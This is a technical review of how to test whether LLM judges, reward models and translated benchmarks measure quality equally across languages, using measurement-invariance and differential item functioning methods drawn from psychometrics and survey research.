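Research on translation shows how to measure level and sensitivity separately. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tests automatic metrics that score translations from English into nine languages. The researchers started with good translations of the same sentences and had GPT-4o insert serious errors, such as a missing phrase or a wrong meaning. Native speakers discarded errors that didn't work as intended. The researchers then combined the remaining errors to make translations with one to five errors in each language. If the errors are equally serious, translations with the same number of errors are equally good.

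The scores differed between languages both in their level and in how quickly they fell. The table gives average scores from two of the metrics:

| Metric | Language | One error | Five errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | German | 91 | 55 | 36 |
| xCOMET | Japanese | 81 | 32 | 49 |
| COMET-Kiwi 23 | German | 61 | 25 | 36 |
| COMET-Kiwi 23 | Japanese | 68 | 40 | 28 |

COMET-Kiwi scores Japanese translations 15 points higher than German ones when they contain five errors, but only 7 points higher when they contain one. A study of bad translations alone would miss that the gap shrinks when there are fewer errors. xCOMET gives German the higher scores, so the languages themselves can't explain which one scores higher.

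The same design would work for preference evaluation, although these metrics aren't general evaluators and a translation with five inserted errors isn't a typical bad translation. Researchers could insert a known number of factual errors into good chatbot answers in several languages and have native speakers check that the errors are equally serious across languages.

### Results that point the other way

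A newer reward model gave scores that varied much less across languages. *CroCo* used Skywork Reward V2, based on Qwen3 8B, to score about 1.28 million answers per language in English and six other European languages. For answers written by the chatbot EuroLLM 9B, the language averages differed by at most about 0.9 points, and scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. If the scores follow a normal curve, a 0.9-point shift would change the pass rate at a median cutoff by about 6 percentage points, far less than the average gap of 33 in Zhou and colleagues' study.

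The two results may be compatible. All seven languages have plenty of text on the web, so the largest shifts might not appear among them. The chatbot also wrote new answers in each language, so the answers weren't translations of one another. If it wrote worse Danish than English and the reward model scored Danish too high, the two effects would partly cancel out.

In other studies, the direction of the shift depends on the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward models favour the main language of their base model's training data, which is nearly the opposite of a bonus for unfamiliar languages. In their tests of cultural awareness, two models based on Llama and Gemma favoured English, while the one used in *CroCo* leaned towards Chinese. Part of this effect may be a penalty for replying in the wrong language. Yin's judges mostly rated an English answer and its Chinese translation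 as tied, and otherwise leaned towards the Chinese version.

Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models judge the results of 55 software tasks, with prompts in eight languages. On a 0–100 scale, GPT-4o gave scores that averaged 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11 points lower in Spanish. Switching judges could therefore change which of two languages appears to have better results.

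To isolate such shifts, Mahmood and colleagues subtracted each judge's average and each language's average from the scores, then added back the overall average:

relative shift = score of this judge in this language − judge's average − language's average + overall average

By this measure, GPT-4o scored 12 points higher than expected in English and 21 points lower in Spanish. Both shifts were larger than the estimated margin of error of about 10 points.

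The calculation can't detect a shift that all judges share. If every judge gave Swahili answers 5 points too few, the language average would also fall by 5 points, and subtracting that average would remove the evidence. Psychologists face the same limit when every item in a translated test shifts together. Detecting a shared shift requires an outside standard, such as human ratings. Mahmood and colleagues cite a study by Hada and colleagues that used 20,000 judgements from native speakers in eight languages and found that the scores the models gave were systematically too high.

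Mahmood and colleagues also collected data that could distinguish a higher intercept from a lower loading. They had five judges grade both the chosen and the rejected responses to 1,500 M-RewardBench items in each of seven languages, including English, Hindi and Arabic. They used the grades to study how the judges ranked relative to one another. Averaging the grades for chosen and rejected responses separately in each language would show whether good answers also score higher in Hindi.

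### Subtracting an offset

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from every score in a language. Zhou and colleagues calculated this offset for each reward model and section as

offset = average score in the language − average score over all languages

Subtracting it from the scores has the same effect as giving each language its own cutoff, and it leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged.

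With the offset, the average gap in pass rates fell from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. Differences between the language averages necessarily disappeared, because Zhou and colleagues subtracted the averages from the same scores they had calculated them from. A stricter test would estimate the offsets on one set of responses and apply them to another.

Some differences between languages remain because the shift isn't the same for every response. Once the language averages were equal, 81.2% of the variation in scores came from differences between responses that held across all the languages. The other 18.8% came from responses that scored unusually high or low in particular languages, which a single adjustment per language can't correct.

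Much of the remaining 11.6-point gap may be due to chance. With only 100 responses per section, unusually high and unusually low scores in a language won't exactly cancel out. If the scores follow a normal curve and 18.8% of their variation is specific to the language, a rough calculation gives an expected gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages, even when the evaluator treats them all equally.

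A cutoff at the median also hides differences in spread between languages. Suppose the corrected scores follow a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.70 in Hindi. A cutoff of zero passes half of the responses in both languages, but a cutoff of 5.92 passes 16% in English and 10% in Hindi. Dividing the corrected scores by each language's standard deviation would remove this difference. *XQ-MEval* tested such a correction on translation metrics and found that it modestly improved how well the scores matched the known quality.

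Applying an offset can also make some scores less accurate if the real problem is a lower loading. In the earlier example with a loading of 0.8, bad responses score 0.4 too high in Hindi and good ones 0.4 too low. Subtracting 0.4 from all the Hindi scores corrects the bad responses but leaves the good ones 0.8 too low. Developers should therefore estimate the correction from responses that cover the full range of quality.

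The responses also need to be parallel. If developers averaged the scores of whatever answers a chatbot wrote in each language, the offset would remove real differences in quality along with the evaluator's bias. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this in a related training method, which rewards a chatbot for answers similar in meaning to a reference answer. Because equivalent texts get different similarity scores in different pairs of languages, the researchers translated 30 reference texts for each pair and used them to adjust the scores.

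Any correction by language also depends on identifying the language correctly, which is unreliable for text that mixes languages.

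## Single items that change when translated

Adjusting every score in a language by the same amount does not correct shifts in the scores of individual responses, such as those in the reward scores that Zhou and colleagues studied. Individual benchmark items can also change in translation, and an average over the whole benchmark may hide this.

MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated from English by hand. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that "Tuesday" became "Thursday" in one translation, which made the question invalid. But one broken question in 250 changes a model's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Thellmann and colleagues found similar faults in machine translations. In a Slovenian question about moral judgements, two answer options became identical, and in a French translation of a history question, the period 600–1450 C.E. became a period before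 the common era.

Translation faults can cancel out in a benchmark's average score. If translation makes 20 items harder and another 20 easier by the same amount, average accuracy stays the same although 40 items have changed. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis checks whether each item is harder or easier than expected, given how well the same models do in that language overall.

### Mathematics and knowledge questions

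Dhar, Peng and Søgaard ran this analysis in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They tested 102 language models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated knowledge test, in seven languages. All these questions have right answers, so the results apply to preference items only by analogy.

The analysis had four steps:

1. They estimated the difficulty of every item separately in each language, using the one-parameter version of the item response formula, which gives every item the same discrimination.
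2. They ranked the items by difficulty in each language. The quarter of items whose ranks varied least across languages became the anchors, which for MGSM meant 63 items.
3. They used the anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, subtracting the shift that the anchors shared.
4. They tested whether each remaining item's shift was larger than chance would explain. With 187 items to test, the usual 5% threshold would flag about nine even if none had shifted. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged items.

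On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci found a rate of 34% in Israel's university entrance test, so these rates aren't extraordinary for translated tests.

Ignoring direction, item difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in the knowledge test. A logit is the unit of difficulty in the formula. If an item becomes one logit harder, a model's chance of answering it correctly falls from 50% to 27%, or from 90% to 77%. Dhar and colleagues put the average change in this chance at about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, and at about 38 points for the flagged items.

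Swahili had by far the highest rate on the knowledge test:

| Language | Knowledge items with DIF | Average shift (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Without Swahili, the average rate would be 24%. In mathematics, Swahili and Telugu shared the highest rate, 63.1%.

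The knowledge test had larger shifts but fewer flagged items, probably because its difficulties were harder to estimate. An item's difficulty is hard to estimate precisely when nearly every model answers it correctly. With 100 models that each have a 50% chance of answering correctly, the standard error of the difficulty is about 0.2 logits, and a difference between two languages has to exceed about 0.55 logits to be significant at the 5% level. If each model has a 97% chance, the difference has to exceed about 1.6 logits. Estimation errors also inflate the average shift, because the average ignores the direction of each shift and so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

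The languages agreed much more on which items were difficult than on how well each item separated strong models from weak ones, which is called discrimination. On MGSM, Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Noise can explain only part of the low agreement on discrimination. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and estimated discrimination within one language, the estimates from the two halves had a correlation of 0.61. A standard correction for that much noise would raise the average correlation between languages only from 0.10 to about 0.14. But if models in one half were closely related to models in the other, the 0.61 is too high and noise explains more of the low agreement.

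Dhar and colleagues didn't test for DIF in discrimination because discrimination was too unstable to provide anchors. This is also a problem for their test of difficulty, since the one-parameter formula assumes equal discrimination. An item that separates models less sharply in Thai than in English may appear to have changed in difficulty.

### Doubts about the anchors and the models

The headline rates cover only the tested items. Dhar and colleagues set aside the items with the most stable ranks as anchors, which left those most likely to show differential item functioning (DIF). If none of the 63 mathematics anchors shifted, the rate for all 250 items is about 36%, not 48%.

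An item can keep its rank even when its difficulty changes. The easiest item in a test can become a full logit harder and still be the easiest, so some very easy or very hard items may have become anchors even though their difficulty shifted.

Any anchors that did shift would make sound items look faulty. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) describes an alternative method that assumes the median item didn't shift. The assumption is correct in the paper's example, where two of five items are easier for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits, and the other three are sound. But it can fail if more than half of the items shift in the same direction. Swahili comes close to that limit, since 69% of the tested knowledge items is about half of all the items. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF without reliable anchors as an unsolved problem.

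Another option is to compare pairs of items, which requires no anchor. If item A is 0.5 logits harder than item B in English and 1.5 logits harder in Hindi, their relative difficulty has changed, but the comparison can't show whether A, B or both changed.

Choosing the anchors from the same answers used in the later tests may also have raised the false alarm rate above its intended level. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns of this problem in methods that select anchors step by step.

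Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from specific items and isn't an inherent property of a language. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because Step 3 subtracts any shift the anchors share. The analysis therefore couldn't have detected a translation that made every item harder by the same amount.

The sample of models is also a reason for doubt, because all 102 had fewer than 20 billion parameters and came from one leaderboard. Models of this size may process Telugu or Swahili poorly, so an accurate translation could show DIF because it contains a word that few of them process correctly, even if a larger model would. Many models on such leaderboards are also versions of the same few base models. If the 102 models carried only as much information as 51 independent ones, the true standard errors would be about 40% larger and some flagged items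 would no longer be significant.

Some of the DIF may come from errors in extracting answers rather than from the questions. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* also found that programs sometimes failed to extract models' answers correctly on MGSM. If one language's way of writing numbers causes more of these errors, the affected items will look harder in that language.

### Traces of English in Chinese questions

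A translation can be accurate and still keep English word order or turns of phrase. Some researchers suspect that this makes translated questions easier for models that learned mostly from English, which inflates their scores. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) call this inflation the translation tax and look for it in Chinese translations.

A language model first translated Chinese questions back into English. Three OpenAI models did slightly better on the original English questions than on the back-translations, by 2.2 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). But back-translation can introduce its own errors, and the interval included zero without GPT-5.4 Mini, which often gave no usable answer.

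DeepSeek's chat model and Qwen Max, both from Chinese developers, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on translated questions than on questions originally written in Chinese. Four other models showed no clear difference. The two sets of questions covered different subjects, so translation may not be the cause.

The experiment closest to a DIF analysis kept the questions the same. A language model rewrote 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content, and five models answered both versions. Rewriting raised accuracy by 2.5 points overall, which could easily be chance. The effect seemed to be concentrated in certain items:

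| Items | Change in accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|
| "High-residue": the three OpenAI models all got the English right, but at least one got the Chinese wrong | +10.3 points |
| "Low-residue": all three got both versions right | −1.5 points |

Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that some items are more fragile than others. But how they selected the items could produce much of the same pattern. They chose the first group because models had made mistakes on the translation, and some of those mistakes would disappear on a second attempt with any new wording. The three models used to select the second group had made no mistakes on it, so their scores could only stay the same or fall. A fairer test would use one set of models to select the items and another to measure the effect of rewriting.

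If the improvement is real, awkward translation made the first group of questions harder, which is the opposite of the suspected tax.

Their checks also found faults that an average would hide. In 2 of 228 items, the Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions. In an early run of the rewriting experiment, a programming error printed the answer letters twice, as in "A. A.", which made model families appear to differ. The difference disappeared after they fixed the error.

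### One model for all languages

Researchers can fit all languages together instead of analysing each one separately. *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (Lior, Frostig and colleagues, 2026) introduced Multilingual-IRT, which allows an item's difficulty to deviate in each language and a model's ability to differ by language. It also splits discrimination into a part for the content and a part for the language. An item whose difficulty deviates strongly in one language may contain a translation error.

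They fitted it to the answers of 25 models on MMLU-Pro-X, a knowledge test in 29 languages. When they hid some of the answers and used it to predict them, its cross-entropy, an error measure that penalises confident wrong predictions most, was 11% to 16% lower than that of the best method based on accuracy alone. It found possible translation errors in all 28 languages other than English. The methods based on accuracy found them mostly in a few languages, possibly because they pick out languages in which models are weak. Someone who knows the language would still need to read the items to confirm the errors.

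In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) asked whether models access local cultural knowledge better in the local language than in English. They made the simpler assumption that a question is equally difficult in every language. About 80 models did worse in the local language on general questions. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the local language had an advantage on cultural questions in 98% of comparisons.

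DIF could account for part of that advantage. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local languages, while the cultural ones were written in the local languages and translated into English. Suppose translation makes a question 0.3 logits harder in either direction. The local language then looks 0.3 logits too weak on general questions and 0.3 too strong on cultural ones, so its estimated advantage is 0.6 logits too large. The reported advantage averaged between 0.68 and 0.95 logits, depending on the group of languages. Native speakers had removed poor English translations of the cultural questions, which makes a bias of that size less likely but doesn't rule it out.

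### What exists for preference items

No one appears to have published a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of translated preference items. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls even the use of item response theory to find DIF between model families "still nascent".

The closest work concerns wrong labels in English. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models, including six reward models, to seven benchmarks, among them RewardBench. For each item, they checked whether stronger models were less likely to agree with the label, a sign that the label may be wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, according to a strong language model that reviewed the answers.

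Of the RewardBench items that could be analysed, 13% were flagged in Chat, 10% in Chat Hard, 4% in Safety and less than 1% in Reasoning. One chosen response about business etiquette in Japan claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Translating such an item without changing its label repeats the mistake in each new language.

The same check could reveal items where translation has reversed which response people prefer. Gureja and colleagues report cases where people reading a translation preferred the response that the English label marks as worse. If stronger evaluators are more likely than weaker ones to reject a label in Hindi, but accept it in English, the item has probably changed in this way. A one-parameter analysis would show only that the item had become harder.

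### How to run one on M-RewardBench

Gureja and colleagues have released M-RewardBench publicly, so researchers could run a DIF analysis on it without new translations. They would start with a table with one row for each evaluator and one column for each item in each language, marking 1 where the evaluator prefers the chosen response and 0 where it doesn't. With 2,869 items, 24 languages including English, and 100 evaluators, the table has about 6.9 million entries. Judges need to see each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first answer doesn't look like DIF.

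Some items will be uninformative. Land and Bikel removed 526 of their 2,652 RewardBench items before the analysis, mainly because all the generative models gave the same answer.

**Number of evaluators.** Preference items require more evaluators than open questions do, because an evaluator that guesses is right half the time. If the formula includes a floor of 50%, an answer to an item of matching difficulty carries only a third as much information as it would without guessing. The table gives a rough calculation of the smallest shift between two languages that would be significant at the 5% level, assuming independent evaluators of known ability:

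| Evaluators | Smallest significant shift | What it does to a 75% chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.9 logits | Falls to 56% |
| 100 | 1.0 logits | Falls to 64% |
| 400 | 0.5 logits | Falls to 69% |

The 25 evaluators that Gureja and colleagues selected would therefore reveal only drastic changes, and correcting for thousands of tests would raise these thresholds further. Land and Bikel's search for wrong labels was also less accurate with fewer models. Of the 100 items it ranked as most suspicious, 98% were mislabelled when it used all 114 models, 90% when it used 29, and 71% when it used 7. Analysing all the languages jointly, as Multilingual-IRT does, might make better use of a small group of evaluators.

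**Related models.** A hundred evaluators can provide far less information than is assumed in the table. If they come from 20 families of five, and errors within each family have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 33, independent evaluators. Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's, and still considered their effective number to be below 114. Researchers could repeat the analysis many times with a random selection of whole families to see which flags depend on one family.

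It would be safer to choose anchors within each section than to use computer code as the anchor for every section. A program stays the same when the request for it is in Hindi, but judging code and judging Hindi prose are different skills. If an evaluator is good at the first and poor at the second, code anchors would make nearly all the chat items appear to have DIF. Bilingual readers could pick items whose two responses differ as clearly in Hindi as in English, without seeing the evaluators' results. The researchers could then repeat the analysis with a second set of anchors and trust the flags that appear both times.

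A flagged item behaves differently in two languages, but its translation may be fine. Bilingual reviewers would have to decide whether the translation changed one of the responses, Hindi speakers disagree with the label, or the item is sound and the evaluators misjudge it. They should read flagged and unflagged items mixed together, without knowing which are which, because people who expect a fault tend to find one. If the flagged share were as high as in the knowledge test, about 900 items would be flagged in each language. Reviewers could start with the items that shift most and a random sample of the rest.

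Analysing the judge models' mistakes can't replace this review, because people and models struggle with different cases. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 judges with human raters on 1,600 English summaries, which the raters had graded separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judges' and raters' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. Cong and colleagues also measured difficulty by how far the ratings departed from what a statistical model predicted, given the summary's quality and each rater's strictness. Difficulty for people and difficulty for judges correlated at 0.28 for whole summaries and only 0.15 when each of the four grades counted separately. Analysing the judges' mistakes may therefore miss a translated item that confuses people.

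## How much invariance a comparison needs

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard found that a third to a half of the items they tested changed in difficulty after translation. At that rate, few multilingual benchmarks would pass a strict test of invariance. International surveys usually fail such tests too, and researchers disagree about whether this rules out comparisons between countries.

### The strict view

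On the strict view, researchers can compare the averages of two groups only if the scale has scalar invariance, meaning equal loadings and intercepts across the groups. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues hold in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that comparisons are meaningful and unbiased only if the scale is invariant.

Suppose a judge gives a chatbot's English answers an average of 3.7 and its Hindi answers 3.3. If we don't know whether the judge's intercepts are equal for the two languages, the gap of 0.4 could come from the answers, the judge or both.

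The gap is therefore uninterpretable when the bias is unknown, but it could still be informative if the bias had a known limit. If bilingual readers established that the loadings are equal and the intercepts differ by at most 0.1, at least 0.3 of the gap would be real. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, points to methodologists who ask how far unequal loadings and intercepts would change a study's conclusions, which a standard invariance test doesn't measure.

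### The dispute over emancipative values

Much of the dispute concerns political scientist Christian Welzel's index of "emancipative values", which combines twelve World Values Survey questions on subjects such as gender equality, divorce and children's independence. The answers relate to one another differently in different countries, so the index fails the standard invariance tests. In *Non-Invariance?* (2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue that such failures are inconclusive and have little practical effect.

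Their first argument is that an average near the end of a scale limits how much answers can vary. If answers in one country average 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, their variance can be as high as 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. If answers in a second country average 1.5, their variance can't exceed 0.5 × 8.5 = 4.25. Answers in the second country have less room to vary together, so the estimated loadings may differ even if people in both countries understand the questions the same way. The same could happen with a judge that gives nearly every answer a 4 or a 5.

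In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that this overlooks factor models for ordered categories. These models treat each rating as a range on an unbounded underlying scale, so answers near the end of the rating scale needn't distort the loadings. This is a good answer if enough people choose ratings away from the end. If 99% choose the lowest rating, the remaining answers provide little information about the loadings.

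The second argument concerns what kind of measure an index is. Factor analysis assumes a reflective measure, in which the construct causes the answers. In a formative measure, the parts add up to the construct. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a survey can measure by adding up the units that people drink as beer, wine and spirits, even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine. Different mixtures of answers can produce similar totals, which Welzel calls "compositional substitutability" in a passage reproduced in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016). Welzel and colleagues therefore judge an index by whether it correlates with other variables as theory predicts.

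Many grading rubrics are formative, meaning that the total is built from separate parts. A judge may add up grades for accuracy, tone and depth, and an accurate answer can still be rude. Sokolov (2021) notes in *Comparability of Formative Measures* that the usual factor models can't check the quality of such measures, because the parts don't have to correlate strongly. But each part still has to be graded to the same standard in every language. If a judge gives Hindi answers an extra half point for tone, their totals are half a point too high, whether or not tone correlates with accuracy.

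Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason to treat values as formative. They also point out that correlations with other variables are informative only if the scores are already comparable. For example, if people in richer countries are more inclined to give interviewers liberal answers, whatever they believe, the index will correlate with wealth even when values are the same everywhere. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, make a similar objection, although they agree that researchers shouldn't rely narrowly on factor analysis.

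Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert's (2023) rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, offers a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. The proof supports the claim that a failed invariance test is inconclusive, but it doesn't establish that the scores are comparable. The two sides can therefore both be right that the other's evidence is weak.

### Averaging over items that disagree

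Robitzsch and Lüdtke, two critics whom Bratt discusses, argue that a comparison can be meaningful even when the items give different results. Medical researchers, for instance, report the average effect of a drug even though it helps some patients more than others.

In the earlier three-item example of anchors, items A, B and C were 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1 harder in Hindi when each language had its own scale. An analyst who removes C as faulty concludes that the Hindi group is 0.5 less able, while one who averages all three items gets 0.7. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that which is right can't be settled by statistics alone. If C is harder because the Hindi group lacks a skill that the test is meant to cover, removing it leaves out part of the construct. If C is mistranslated, keeping it makes the Hindi group look less able than it is.

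They also criticise partial invariance, in which researchers let faulty items differ between groups. With three or more languages, researchers may compare Hindi with English using items A and B, but Hindi with Arabic using B and C, so the two comparisons measure slightly different things.

Averaging is reasonable if the differences between items are part of the construct or cancel out. Translation errors aren't part of the construct, and they won't cancel out if most of them make items harder. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept that researchers have to establish equivalence in other ways, such as checking the translations, and consider invariance tests useful for finding problems.

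David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner are more concerned about the effect on research. In a passage that Bratt quotes, they call the "prohibitionist tone" of the literature unhelpful and discouraging. They worry that researchers who collect data in several countries will be worse off than those who survey only their own campus. Rejecting every multilingual benchmark with a few unstable items would have a similar effect, because developers would have to rely on English results, which are even weaker evidence about Hindi. This is a good reason to publish the benchmark along with the failed test, but it doesn't make the averages more trustworthy.

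### Approximate invariance and alignment

Approximate invariance is a compromise that allows loadings and intercepts to differ a little between groups. One version assumes many small differences centred on zero. Another is the alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014. It searches for a solution in which most differences are tiny and a few are large.

Alignment starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. It then sets the groups' averages and spreads so that as many loadings and intercepts as possible nearly match. It does this by minimising a total penalty that grows roughly with the square root of each remaining difference. In the three-item example, assuming the Hindi group is 0.5 less able leaves differences of 0, 0 and 0.6, whose square roots add up to 0.77. Assuming 0.7 leaves 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, whose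 square roots add up to 1.53. Alignment therefore uses 0.5 and treats C as the exception.

Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that comparisons are usually valid if no more than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ significantly from their averages across groups. They later accepted higher shares. But alignment can fail, as can the choice of anchor items, if most items shift in the same direction.

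Bratt compared alignment with plain averages, using European Social Survey answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries. Three questions measured trust in other people and three measured trust in political institutions, all on a scale from 0 to 10. Scalar invariance failed across countries. When Bratt used alignment to analyse both kinds of trust together, 30% to 66% of the loadings and intercepts differed, well above the original guideline.

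Despite this, plain country averages correlated with the aligned scores at 0.994 to 0.999 for trust in people and 0.983 to 0.998 for political trust. Bratt concludes that plain averages can be good enough for describing countries but warns that they make the results look too certain. In the latest round, countries' confidence intervals for political trust overlapped by 5.5% with plain averages and 10.1% with alignment.

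The high correlations show that the adjustment made little difference, not that the averages are right. Both methods use the same answers, so neither can detect a shift that all the questions share. In a survey round during the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. People probably report less trust when no interviewer is present. Bratt uses this known change in method to argue that passing an invariance test doesn't guarantee comparable measurements.

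### Comparing averages and judging single answers

Some of the disagreement about invariance arises because scores are used for different purposes. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace invariance testing to concerns about fairness when institutions select individuals, for example for jobs. They argue that its standards rarely suit comparisons between cultures. Even if they are right, those standards may still suit a safety filter, which accepts or rejects responses one at a time, much as an employer does with applicants.

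A filter may need more than scalar invariance. Meredith's argument for strict invariance was that people of equal ability should have the same chance of passing. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, asks the reverse question: do people with the same score have the same expected ability? Applied to chatbot answers, Sočan's formula is

expected quality = (1 − reliability) × average quality in the language + reliability × quality implied by the score

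Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose it is 0.8 in both languages, and quality averages 0 in English and −1 in Hindi. If an answer in each language gets a score that implies a quality of 1, the expected quality is 0.8 for the English answer and 0.6 for the Hindi one. The Hindi estimate is lower because scores contain noise, and a high score is more likely to be due to luck where average quality is lower.

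A developer could correct for this by setting a higher cutoff for Hindi, but good Hindi answers would then be less likely to pass than equally good English ones. The two kinds of fairness conflict whenever average quality differs between languages. Sočan shows that the problem is small when reliability is high.

*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that comparing plain averages of ordered categories, such as grades from 1 to 5, requires strict invariance, including equal noise. Suppose a judge's underlying impression of an excellent answer averages 5 in two languages, and the judge rounds to the nearest grade, up to 5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first language and 1 in the second, the average grade is 4.84 in the first and 4.62 in the second, because noise can lower the grade but can't raise it above 5. The judge would seem harsher in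 the second language although it was only less consistent.

### Whether the tests apply to language models

Psychologists designed these tests for people. A benchmark replaces the people with language models, which may not answer a questionnaire the way people do.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a questionnaire that measures five personality traits in people, and told the models to imitate 100 characters so that their answers would vary. The five-trait statistical model fitted the answers badly, with a comparative fit index between 0.24 and 0.58, below the usual minimum of 0.95. The index for human answers to a similar questionnaire was also below the minimum, at 0.71. But when the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, the index was 0.90 for people and at most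 0.61 for the language models.

Because the human model didn't fit, they couldn't test whether loadings and intercepts were equal for people and language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong with a single item. The statement "I am someone who is inventive" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in people, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained 6%.

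They also ask what population a sample of models is supposed to represent. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of the same few base models. We also can't assume that a test is invariant between models. For example, additional training on legal questions can raise a model's score on a broad knowledge test without making it more capable in general.

Models' answers can have structure even when human questionnaires give poor results. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about how chatbots behave, such as whether they refuse too often, and gave them to models from 17 developers. The answers produced five factors, which appeared again in a second set of answers from the same models and mostly remained when Contreras left out each developer in turn. But the strict factor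 model fitted badly (a comparative fit index of 0.53), and the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with how people rated their behaviour. Contreras counted the sample as 25, although each model answered every item 30 times, because repeated answers from one model aren't independent.

The personality results are weak evidence against analysing preference benchmarks in this way, because models describe themselves in a questionnaire, whereas evaluators answering a preference item do the task that developers want them to do. The sampling problem is more serious. An item flagged by a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of 100 evaluators may work normally for next year's evaluators. However, a developer choosing among five evaluators doesn't need to generalise to a population of models, and can instead treat the items as the sample and calculate how much the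 results would vary with different items.

The objection is much weaker when an evaluator scores responses, because the evaluator is then the measuring instrument and the sample consists of texts. Researchers can draw thousands of texts at random from the requests that a filter will handle, and create pairs that differ only in language. They may not need a factor model. If bilingual people rate the quality of the texts, regressing the evaluator's scores on those ratings in each language estimates the loading (the slope) and the intercept. However, the raters have to apply the same standard in both languages, and texts from one chatbot or one translation system would still be a narrow sample.

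### What each decision requires

A reward used to train a chatbot needs metric invariance, because the gap between two answers' rewards determines how much training changes the chatbot's preference between them. Under the usual RLHF objective, which Rafailov and colleagues analysed, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving one answer rather than the other by exp(reward gap / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose β is 1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give a good answer or a bad one. A reward gap of 1 raises the good answer's share to 73%. If the loading is half as large in Hindi, the gap is 0.5 and the share rises only to 62%. Equal intercepts also matter if the chatbot can choose which language to answer in.

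How much invariance a ranking of chatbots needs depends largely on how the developer combines the languages. Suppose chatbot A has a quality of 8 in English and 4 in Hindi, and chatbot B has 6 and 6.5. B is better on average, at 6.25 against 6. If the judge's loading is 1 in English and 0.5 in Hindi, A's average score is 5 and B's is about 4.6, which reverses the order. A higher intercept in Hindi would add the same amount to both chatbots' scores and leave their order unchanged. Ranking the chatbots separately in each language avoids the problem of unequal loadings.

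Rankings can be stable even when scores aren't. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tested the cultural values of 20 models and gave 11 of them the same questions in Russian. The order of the models largely held across languages, topics and other changes, while individual scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The test had no right answers, so it is only indirect evidence about rankings of quality.

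| Decision | Invariance required | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an evaluator within one language | None between languages | Compare each evaluator's choices with those of native speakers, using items that suit the language |
| Comparing an evaluator's accuracy between languages | Scalar invariance of the benchmark: items with equal difficulty and discrimination | Run a DIF analysis with anchors that bilingual readers have approved, and have bilingual people answer both versions |
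| Using one global threshold | Scalar, or strict if equally good answers must have the same chance of passing | Compare pass rates at the real cutoff for answers of equal quality, both good and bad |
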